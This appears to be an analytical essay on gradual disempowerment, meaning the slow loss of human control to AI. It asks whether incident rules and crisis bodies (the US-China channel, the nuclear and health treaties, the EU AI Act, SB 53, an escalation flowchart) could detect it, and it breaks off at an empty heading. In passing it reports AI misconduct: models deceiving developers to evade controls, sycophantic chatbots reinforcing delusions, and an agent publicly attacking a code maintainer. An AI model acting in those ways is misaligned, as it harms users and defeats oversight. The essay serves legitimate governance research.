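# Crisis-oriented international AI institutions and the gradual loss of human control

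## Gradual disempowerment and the bodies built for AI crises

Gradual disempowerment is the slow, possibly irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces people in them. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues. Until then, most discussion of catastrophic AI risk had dealt with abrupt disasters, such as a cyberattack, a new bioweapon or a rogue system that seizes power.

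Governments have begun to prepare for AI emergencies with hotlines, incident-reporting requirements and response plans. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Here, "crisis body" means any international institution or arrangement meant to act on emergencies. Crisis bodies respond to events, but people might lose control of their societies gradually, without any incident that could be reported over a hotline. Whether crisis bodies can help therefore depends on how that gradual loss would happen and on what the bodies do day to day.

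### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that today's economies, cultures and states mostly give people something like what they want. They call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to single AI systems, and they do not mean that the results are just or that everybody is content. People maintain this alignment partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. It also persists because economies, cultures and states run on human labour and thought, so a state that starves its workforce soon loses the labour it needs. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

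In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and *Gradual Disempowerment* puts labour's share of GDP at around 60% for over a century. People earn money by being useful to someone and then spend it, which gives firms a reason to make what they want. Earlier machines left this loop intact. The calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI may take over those decisions too. Money would then stop flowing mainly to workers, and firms would have less reason to make what former workers want to buy.

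Humans could gradually lose control without anyone intending it, even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asks. A firm that keeps a human in every decision loses business to faster competitors. Training an expert takes years, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers must pay minimum wages and social contributions for human staff but almost nothing comparable for software. When students expect machines to take over a skill, they stop learning it, so machines take it over sooner.

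*Gradual Disempowerment* applies evolutionary theory to culture, treating beliefs, practices and works of art as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant needed human carriers, so an ideology that ruined its community tended to vanish with it. AI systems can write, recommend and increasingly consume cultural material, so a harmful idea could keep spreading among them without human carriers. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile persona that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted its outbursts, the posts became part of the training data for later models, and other companies' models adopted the same persona after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small, as the paper acknowledges, and the case shows only that a cultural pattern can persist in AI models.

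States depend on people for taxes, soldiers, police and officials. An officer can refuse an order, and a government funded by taxes needs its citizens to be productive and reasonably cooperative. The gradual disempowerment argument comes closest to having evidence on this point. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or other outside income, rely less on their citizens, and political scientists have found that their governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army while citizens take less part in politics. The analogy supports the direction of the effect better than its size, because even oil states need human police. They show what happens when a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, but not what would happen if it no longer needed people for any of these things.

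Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy state may not be able to rescue a failing economy, or a healthy culture a failing state. Suppose a government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. Citizens can buy things again, but they now depend on the government for their living, while the government no longer depends on them for its revenue. The state must then keep the economy responsive to people when it has less reason than before to be responsive itself. Rules against harmful AI-made culture have a similar drawback, since they give officials power over what citizens read. Companies can also buy influence over politics and opinion, as the tobacco industry did for decades, so those that profit from replacing people can pay to make the replacement easier. If people kept losing influence over the economy, culture and the state, they would end up unable to command resources or influence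 outcomes in any meaningful way, which Kulveit and colleagues think could plausibly end in human extinction.

Some forms of disempowerment would be worse to live through than others. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose their say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they lose the means to look after themselves.

A country under relative disempowerment might have fast growth, low crime and elections held on time. Every household would receive a comfortable payment funded by taxes on AI firms. Ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. Labour's share of national income would be close to zero, and most investment would go into computing infrastructure that serves no purpose a voter could explain. People would be richer than their grandparents but able to change almost nothing. Kulveit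 and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states around them.

Under absolute disempowerment, the same country still looks wealthy in the national accounts, but AI-run firms outbid households for land, energy and raw materials. Food and housing become unaffordable, and suppliers stop providing goods that only people need, while virtual entertainment stays cheap and plentiful. The paper compares people in this state to cattle on an industrial farm, which cannot understand or influence the system they live in.

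Anyone would notice the second country's troubles, but in the first country the usual statistics improve. In the paper's simplified model, inspired by simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before it is complete. A finance ministry tracking wages would see them rise until quite late in the process.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

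In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. Decisive risk is the possibility that an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, typically through a superintelligent system with the wrong goal. Accumulative risk is the possibility that smaller disruptions pile up and weaken societies until a triggering event causes a collapse they cannot recover from.

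Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, surveillance has eroded trust, and household devices have become entry points for criminals. None of these would end civilisation. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents, already unstable markets crash, and riots follow. Governments busy with their own breakdowns cannot respond jointly, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

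Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk closely resembles gradual disempowerment, and Kulveit and colleagues cite her paper as related to their own. But her definition includes a triggering event, whereas the example of the prosperous country described above needs none. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) allows for both possibilities, since harms such as disinformation and concentrated wealth interact until together they "cause or constitute" a catastrophe. The difference matters greatly for a crisis body. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, the hotline is used on the night of the blackouts, when the societies at either end have lost much of their capacity to respond. If the harms merely constitute the catastrophe, the hotline may not be used.

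Kasirzadeh anticipated much of the later debate by arguing that decisive and accumulative AI risks call for different institutions. For decisive risk, she recommends central control of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risk, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch a sector, share data and notice when disruptions are adding up, somewhat as financial regulators watch for risk across a banking system. She wants both, arranged in tiers. Some object that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and she replies that this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring. It does make better monitoring desirable, but it doesn't show that anyone can build it, and she lists identifying early warning signals among the open problems.

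### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that both accounts leave out society's reaction. He objects that every feedback loop in them makes matters worse while people look on. He attributes this to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts to it.

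Jedlička's argument has historical precedents. English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. Resistance to AI has already begun: campaigners have gone on hunger strike, saboteurs have tried to poison training data, and unions in the creative industries have bargained and struck over AI. The workers whom AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers could. Jedlička adds that institutions differ from place to place. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of China's economy would affect AI adoption differently, so he doubts that the same loss of influence would occur in every country. He also expects that fear of very powerful AI could cause upheaval, which he calls the social singularity, before such AI exists.

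Jedlička disputes the later step of the gradual disempowerment argument, in which the separate drifts reinforce one another until the result is permanent and worldwide, and nobody stops them. He does not deny the opening steps, that societies serve people partly because they need people and that AI could remove that need.

The critic makes a good case against a smooth and certain slide into disempowerment, but Kulveit and colleagues claim only a substantial risk and say that intervention is still possible. He goes too far in charging that they ignore countervailing forces. They raise the objection about checks and balances themselves, and they argue that competitors will displace whoever holds out and that police equipped with AI could stop unrest before it mattered. He does show that their treatment of conflict is thin, with only a few paragraphs on what might matter most.

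His historical cases support his position less than they seem to. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikers have leverage because employers need them, and that need is what will disappear according to the gradual disempowerment argument. If so, resistance would be strongest early, while firms and armies still need people, and would weaken as automation succeeds. The point about differing institutions is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back will fall behind, so the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have the least say. Whether that happens depends on how much a country loses by holding back, which neither side estimates.

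Jedlička concedes that some paths may end in disempowerment much as the gradual accounts describe, and that events could follow such paths for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them. A slow loss of control therefore seems to be one possible future among several, and it would probably be rougher than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. A rough version would be easier for crisis bodies to deal with, because emergency institutions know how to notice riots and revolts. A smooth version may be less likely, but these bodies could more easily miss it.

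### What a crisis body does

Much of the vocabulary for AI emergencies comes from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, credit an explainer that Nguyen wrote for The Future Society in May 2025 with separating AI incidents, emergencies and crises. Official definitions vary, but roughly, an incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or, on broader definitions, nearly does. An emergency is a situation that is getting worse fast enough to demand urgent action. A crisis is harm so severe and widespread that it disrupts a whole society. The distinction is useful because a body that catches an incident early may keep it from growing into an emergency or a crisis.

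The bottom of that scale is already in dispute. In December 2025 the organisation brought 36 experts from 12 countries to a closed session in London, and The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* (2026) records where they disagreed. Some definitions require proven damage, while others include near misses. Some cover only malfunctions and accidents, while others include the deliberate misuse of a system that works as designed, such as fraud with a faked video. The disagreement most relevant to gradual disempowerment was over whether an incident has to be a discrete event. When automation rapidly puts large numbers of people out of work, some see technology functioning normally, and others see a harm that somebody should report, or even a crisis. The second view would count part of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe as an incident, even without an error in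 the AI system, while the first would exclude it.

Plans for AI emergencies focus mostly on sudden failures. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research institute RAND, treats loss of control as a kind of critical failure that could spread disruption through essential services and infrastructure. The phrase has a much broader meaning in discussions of gradual disempowerment, which can cause confusion. China classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), and in September 2025 one of its standards committees issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services.

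Crisis bodies in any field have several functions, though not every body performs all of them. They detect crises by gathering signs of trouble. In AI this work is still haphazard, and the London participants observed that incidents come to light mainly through journalists, social media and lawsuits. They notify other governments or an international office, sometimes because a treaty obliges a state to do so within a fixed time. They convene people with authority and people with expertise, in person or on a call. Some can also formally declare that a defined condition exists, which has consequences, as when the World Health Organization declares an international public health emergency.

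The fifth function is response, the part most people picture, such as when engineers shut down a system, governments warn the public or one country sends specialists to another. The sixth is learning, through investigations and rule changes, how to handle the next case better. Few proposals name all six. The Future Society's *International AI governance*, a summary of the group's work, lists its aims as common reporting, secure information sharing, early warning and coordinated response. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AI has no designated body to coordinate a response, no standard way to report incidents across borders and no technical team to diagnose and contain the harm.

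Some of these functions are needed only during a crisis, while others continue between crises. The case studies in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper on how a crisis might lead to international agreement, suggest that governance born of a crisis works best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. A good crisis body therefore maintains its monitoring instruments and keeps experts on call between crises. The same staff could conceivably also watch for slower developments, such as a gradual loss of human control.

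Most of these arrangements, however, depend on a trigger, a condition that must be met before anyone notifies the body or the body may act. A notification deadline has to run from a particular moment, and a response team has to be sent to a particular place. In the prosperous country with punctual elections and idle voters, an official who wanted to raise the alarm would struggle to say what had happened, or when. Which of the six functions need an event before they can begin?

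## What sets off a hotline or a duty to notify

Notification depends on an event more than any other function of a crisis body does, because an official has to decide that something has happened before telling anyone. Governments have agreed on several sets of rules for making that decision, some for AI and others, decades older, for nuclear accidents and epidemics. Each set has to settle which events require notification, who judges that one has happened, how fast they must act and whom they tell.

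An imaginary ministry can serve as a test case. In the first year, officials use AI to summarise letters. In the second, it drafts regulations, which officials edit. By the third, it decides routine benefit claims while officials sign the decisions in batches. In the fourth, the minister starts asking it which policies to consider. At the end of the fifth, the last officials who could do the work without it retire. The AI works as its makers intended throughout, claimants get their answers sooner, and the ministry costs less to run.

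### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US-China channel began as a proposal by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who suggested an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). China was slower to commit itself in public. Its commerce ministry described the talks as the two countries' first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). On the same day, a New York Times reporter asked the foreign ministry to confirm that China had agreed to an emergency hotline. The spokesman neither confirmed nor denied it and referred the reporter to the department in charge (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？*, 2026).

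On 25 September, the night Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington ended, the White House announced that the two countries had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (Berkowitz, 2026: *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The Chinese version, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), describes a dialogue on artificial intelligence and "a communication channel for AI-related incidents". The White House said that both leaders had adopted the American term, so the two phrases probably cover the same technology. If "SI incidents" were read narrowly to mean only those involving the most advanced models, however, the term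 would leave out much of what the Chinese phrase covers.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House text lacks a definition. The Chinese statement was a single page and "light on details", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The original American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the unsettled point is who judges whether a threat is serious enough, and that China does not want one side to set the threshold alone.

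Huxiu also retells a CNN report that shows what such a channel might be for. In the spring of 2026, intelligence analysts at the US special operations command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu infers from the dates that this episode led to the channel, though neither government has said so. The episode fits the idea of an incident very well, since it involved a specific ship, a false report and an operation that had to be called off. But to use the channel, the United States would have had to tell China about a plan to board a Chinese ship, and it isn't obvious that any definition of an incident would have required that.

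In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen dialogue would share methods for testing models and create a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). That implies that the government responsible for the model decides whether to call. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a serious incident or what the other side should do after an alert. EconoTimes cites Christopher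 LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

The November AI talks between China and the US were supposed to fill some of these gaps. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to Chinese state television, listed topics the talks could cover: common risk grades, which events to report, how fast, what information to share and what should follow if a country fails to report. These are the right questions for defining a trigger, but the commentary was not an official agenda.

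Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. In the official Chinese account, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither account mentions the incident channel. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for November and did not report that it had taken place. Neither side had explained how the military understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). So the leaders agreed on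 a principle, but there is no public record of a separate dialogue session or of an agreed list of reportable incidents.

Proposals to go further also focus on emergencies. In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the Cold War hotline to Moscow. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) lists the hotline's triggers as a major AI malfunction, loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatens either country's security. Her wider plan comes closer to the ministry's case because it calls for meaningful human oversight of automated decisions about jobs, health care and essential services, and human review of contested ones. But those would be domestic rules, and nothing in them would trigger a call to Beijing. The Trump administration is wary of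 anything broader. Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

In the Caixin piece, Gilad Abiri objects that incident notification starts only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Such requirements would apply earlier, but they would still be tied to a specific event, the release. The ministry could use a single approved product for all five years, with no further release to trigger them.

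### Nuclear accidents

Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April. The Soviet Union announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

The convention's duty to notify applies when two conditions are met. First, an accident at a nuclear facility, or in an activity such as the transport of nuclear fuel, must release radioactive material or be likely to. Second, the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a quantity that could matter for another country's radiological safety. The state responsible for the facility decides whether both conditions are met. If they are, it must notify the International Atomic Energy Agency and, either directly or through the agency, the countries that may be affected.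 It must do so "forthwith", but the convention sets no deadline in hours. Each country must keep a contact point available at all times. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although states may report them voluntarily.

The convention also requires a notifying state to supply the time of the accident, its exact location where appropriate, its nature, the facility involved, the "assumed or established cause", and details such as weather conditions and the expected behaviour of the release. Most of these items would be meaningless for a harm that had no beginning.

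The convention's trigger is narrow for a good reason. A duty to notify has force only if other governments can tell when a state has neglected it, and a precise event makes that possible. Fallout also helps expose a failure to notify, because it drifts across borders and can be detected by instruments in other countries. If the convention had asked states to report any worrying decline in nuclear safety, each would have decided for itself what was worrying, and most would probably have reported nothing. Loosening the trigger for an AI hotline would likewise make the duty to notify easier to evade.

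### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, have a much more flexible trigger. Until 2005, states had to report cases of only three diseases: cholera, plague and yellow fever. The 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), caused by a virus not on that list, clearly showed the weakness of that approach. The revised regulations kept a short list of diseases that always require notification, such as smallpox and SARS, and added a general test in Annex 2.

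Under the test, a national health authority assesses whether the event's public health impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, and whether there is a significant risk of international spread or of restrictions on international travel or trade. If at least two of these four criteria are met, the state must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment, regardless of when the first infection occurred. The regulations separately call for national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

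After a state notifies the WHO, the organization's director-general consults the state and a committee of experts, then decides whether to declare a public health emergency of international concern. The regulations define such an emergency as an extraordinary event that poses a health risk to other states through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources, including the press, and ask the government concerned to verify them, with a first reply due within 24 hours. A state that wants to stay silent therefore has less power to prevent an alarm than it would under the nuclear convention.

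The test can cover a disease that no one has named, and Annex 2 treats an unknown cause as itself a reason for concern. But it still requires an "event", which the regulations define as "a manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". An event in this sense can last for years. The WHO declared the spread of polio an emergency in 2014 and renewed the declaration for more than a decade.

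### Incident rules for AI

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that provides a high-risk AI system has to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. High-risk systems are those the Act lists as having the greatest potential to harm people, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide on public benefits. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights.

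The provider judges whether its system caused the incident. It must report as soon as it establishes a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of infrastructure. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

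California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI (the most advanced models), sets a higher bar. It covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury. The second is a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. The third is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The fourth is actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident, or tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

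The California law's definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from "a single incident". It therefore excludes harm that accumulates across incidents, such as losses of more than $1 billion caused by many small failures over five years.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, has the loosest trigger. Its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents but accepted no deadline, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They include France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China. The Call sets no common limits on risk, so each signatory will in practice have to judge for itself which incidents are serious.

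| Arrangement | When it happened | Where it happened | What caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China channel | The moment of a "serious incident", which neither side has defined | One country's AI models | A problem involving those models |
| 1986 nuclear convention | The time of the accident | A nuclear facility or activity, and the border its release may cross | An accident, with its assumed or established cause |
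| International Health Regulations | An event that authorities have just assessed | A state's territory | A disease or other health hazard, even an unidentified one |
| EU AI Act | An incident whose discovery starts a deadline | The member state where it occurred | An AI system, with at least a likely causal link |
| California's SB 53 | An incident whose discovery starts a deadline | One developer's frontier model | Theft, loss of control, deception or a catastrophic harm |
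| Paris Call | The moment of a "serious incident", without a common definition | Not specified | An AI system |

In the AI rules, the "place" is often a particular model rather than a geographic location. That makes little difference to the ministry, which might use several models from different suppliers over five years and would have trouble naming one as the source of its problem.

### Five years in the ministry

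An official who filled in the nuclear convention's form for the ministry would have to leave the time of the accident blank. The official could give the date of each contract or software update, but none of them was the accident. The change also doesn't cross borders the way radiation does. It may spread when other governments copy the ministry because its costs have fallen, but they do so by choice and usually with some pride.

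The health regulations come closer. Suppose a government applied their four questions to the ministry in its fifth year. The impact is arguably serious, since none of the remaining staff can draft a regulation or check a refused claim without the system. There is also a risk of international spread if other governments are doing the same. Two yes answers would be enough for notification. This is the strongest case for thinking that an existing trigger, with its wording adapted, could catch a gradual loss of control.

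The difficulty is getting anyone to ask the questions in the fifth year. Health authorities run the test when surveillance finds something that stands out, such as a number of cases that is large for the place, time or population, which Annex 2 lists as one possible sign of serious impact. In the ministry, nothing stands out from the year before. An official who asked each year whether the latest change was serious or unexpected would answer no, because each change was modest and the ministry had announced it in advance. The answer becomes yes only if somebody compares the fifth year with the time before the ministry used AI, and nobody running an event-based test has a reason to look back that far.

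The AI Act would cover parts of this scenario. Deciding on benefit claims is a high-risk use, and if the system wrongly refused disabled claimants in breach of their rights, the provider might have to report a serious incident within 15 days. The provider would then correct the fault, which is the rule's purpose, but a more accurate system would give the ministry another reason to rely on it. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include drafting regulations or advising ministers, the work through which officials have most influence over the state.

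A lawyer might still argue that the whole change falls within the Act. The Act requires competent people to oversee high-risk systems, partly to protect fundamental rights. If the officials who sign the batches can no longer judge the decisions, the ministry may have breached that requirement, and a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights can be a serious incident. This is the best legal argument available and might persuade a sympathetic regulator, but it has two weaknesses. First, the definition requires an incident or malfunction of the AI system that leads to the breach, and here the system works while the people around it lose their skills. Second, the main duty to report lies with the provider, which would have to tell the authorities that its customer had become too dependent on its product.

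SB 53 would not apply to the ministry unless the model killed or injured someone, deceived its developer in a dangerous way or caused a catastrophe in a single incident. Years of slightly worse policy would not qualify, however much harm they did. The US-China channel and the Paris Call leave more room, since neither has a definition that excludes the ministry, and the word "serious" could in principle cover it. But Bessent described the channel as a way to give swift warning about models, and a government that told Beijing its civil servants had lost the skill of drafting would be revealing a weakness to a rival that could do nothing about it.

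The officials who sign the decisions are the people most likely to notice the change. Members of the public can use California's reporting system only for critical safety incidents, and anyone can complain to a regulator under the AI Act if they suspect an infringement. An official who had noticed only that they could not remember when the ministry last overruled the machine would have neither an incident nor an infringement to report.

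## A test of alarm rules on harms that build up slowly

A better rule might give that official something to report. In 2026 Gomez and colleagues, five researchers from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce and one from The Future Society, drew up a rule for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten cases. They based it on considerations that recurred in several of the laws and treaties described above and in rules from banking, aviation and cybersecurity. They described the work in a short workshop paper and in a longer companion text that follows each case step by step. The two texts differ in places, including on the slowest harm in the test.

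### Eight gates and three outcomes

The rule is a flowchart with three possible results. "Escalate" means that countries must coordinate a response. "Alert" means that they should share information or offer support. "Discard" means that the incident calls for no international action. Assessors work through eight gates in order:

1. They decide whether AI helped cause the incident, and how confident they are. If AI played no part they discard it, but if the evidence is weak they keep it provisionally.
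2. They check whether existing law excludes the field, as the EU AI Act excludes military systems.
3. They escalate at once, without waiting for harm, if a model has given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, if someone has stolen the weights of a dangerous model, or if the developer can't confirm that it is able to correct the system or shut it down.
4. They look for earlier incidents with the same root cause and assess any they find as a single cluster.
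5. They place the harm in one or more of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss or damage to democratic norms, and rate it in each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A 4 or 5 in any category leads to escalation.
6. They escalate if harm has occurred in at least two countries, or if it is spreading across borders and somebody abroad must act to contain it.
7. They escalate if permanent damage in one country has consequences for others, even when the incident itself has stopped spreading.
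8. They issue an alert if a near miss could have reached level 4 or 5 and similar systems elsewhere might fail in the same way. They discard whatever is left.

The fourth gate matters most for slow harms. Incidents with a shared technical cause, such as a common model or component, must fall within about 30 days of each other. The window is about 60 days for incidents that involve similar products or similar users, such as people who use companion chatbots. It is about 90 days if models from different companies have independently developed the same bad behaviour, because a pattern across unrelated firms takes longer to notice.

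| Incident | Result | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity 4 |
| Users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people without their consent | Escalate | Grouping, then spread across borders |
| Security researchers got into an exposed database on Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | Near miss |
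| Psychological harm linked to chatbots | Escalate | Grouping, then spread across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Hazard that could grow |
| Alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israeli military's reported use of AI to select targets in Gaza | Discard | Military exclusion |
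| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |
| Influence campaign funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate | Grouping, then severity 4 to 5 |
| Russian-linked websites seeded disinformation for AI models to train on | Escalate | Grouping, then severity 4 to 5 |

Five cases escalated, two produced alerts, and the assessors discarded three. The rule worked best on sudden, severe events with a traceable cause, such as the hacking campaign. Gomez and colleagues also altered the facts to see when a result would change. For example, if the ricin plotter had demonstrably used AI to make the poison, the case would have escalated at the third gate.

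### Chatbots and mental illness

The main evidence in the chatbot case comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a post about work with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a separate 0.15% show signs of planning or intending suicide. Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* puts the first group at about 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. The same arithmetic gives 1.2 million for the second. Gomez and colleagues give about 500,000 for the two groups combined, which is too low. But OpenAI's figures count everyone who shows signs of illness, including some people who would have been ill without a chatbot.

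If assessors examined one of these users, a man whose chatbot had affirmed his delusions for a month before he recovered, they would first have to decide whether he would have fallen ill without the chatbot. Nobody can know that about one person. His harm would probably rate 3 or less. It would also stay within one country and do no permanent damage, so they would discard his case, and then the next one for the same reasons. A suicide would count as more serious, but assessors still could not be sure that the chatbot caused it.

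The result changed when the assessors grouped the cases. Several companies' models tend to flatter users and reinforce their emotions, so the assessors treated the separate cases as one cluster with a common cause. They could then consider the deaths, hospital admissions and hundreds of thousands of affected users together. They had only medium confidence that AI had caused the harm, but the rule allows a case to proceed at that level.

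The severity scale still fitted badly. Its upper levels describe tangible outcomes, and it has no descriptor for distress or emotional dependence. The companion text also rates the chatbot harm inconsistently. Its step-by-step trace gives the cluster a 4, but its discussion of the results says that the harm scored 3 in several categories, that none reached 4, and that the case escalated only because the harm crossed borders. The rule has no way of adding scores across categories, and the discussion calls the severity gate "essentially non-functional" for manipulation and psychological harm. Two governments would probably also rate the same case differently, since one team did.

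Even the cross-border finding was an inference. OpenAI gave no breakdown by country, and most reports of lawsuits and hospital admissions came from the United States. The assessors reasoned that the harm must occur everywhere because people use the models everywhere. That is very likely true, but a government that wanted to avoid an alarm could easily ask for proof.

The scale has since improved. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which maintains it, now has 13 categories, including one for psychological harm. But the tracker still rates individual incidents and, according to its own description, misses diffuse harms such as labour displacement.

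### Why rules miss harms

Gomez and colleagues trace missed harms to four features of existing rules. The simplest is that the rules apply only after harm is confirmed. A developer can see the theft of a model's weights but may never learn of the damage, so the theft can go unreported under California's rule, which requires death or injury. Gomez and colleagues propose escalating before any harm occurs when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. A slow loss of control would not qualify because it would leave years to intervene.

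Rules also go wrong when incidents are assessed one at a time. At the peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, each of which might rate only 2 or 3. In finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) deals with this problem by requiring firms to combine computer failures that share a cause and occur within six months.

Any such window can miss connections between events, as the Russian influence campaign showed. Intelligence analysts and journalists connected the campaign's parts months or years after the events, and the rule cannot reopen a window that has closed. In the imaginary ministry, each big change came about a year after the last, so assessors would have considered each one separately, even though all had the same cause.

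Some thresholds are impossible to check in practice. The AI Act, for example, refers to breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. To check for these, somebody would have to list every such obligation, decide what breaches it, and find a sign of the breach in a developer's data. California's numerical thresholds are much easier to check, but they leave out a cyberattack that causes documented psychological harm to 10,000 people.

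The fourth feature is the assumption that harm comes in discrete events. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for low-severity harms spread over large populations, with no clear start, no end and no single incident to isolate. Their examples are psychological harm from chatbots, cumulative manipulation and the gradual decay of reliable information.

### An alarm that never stops

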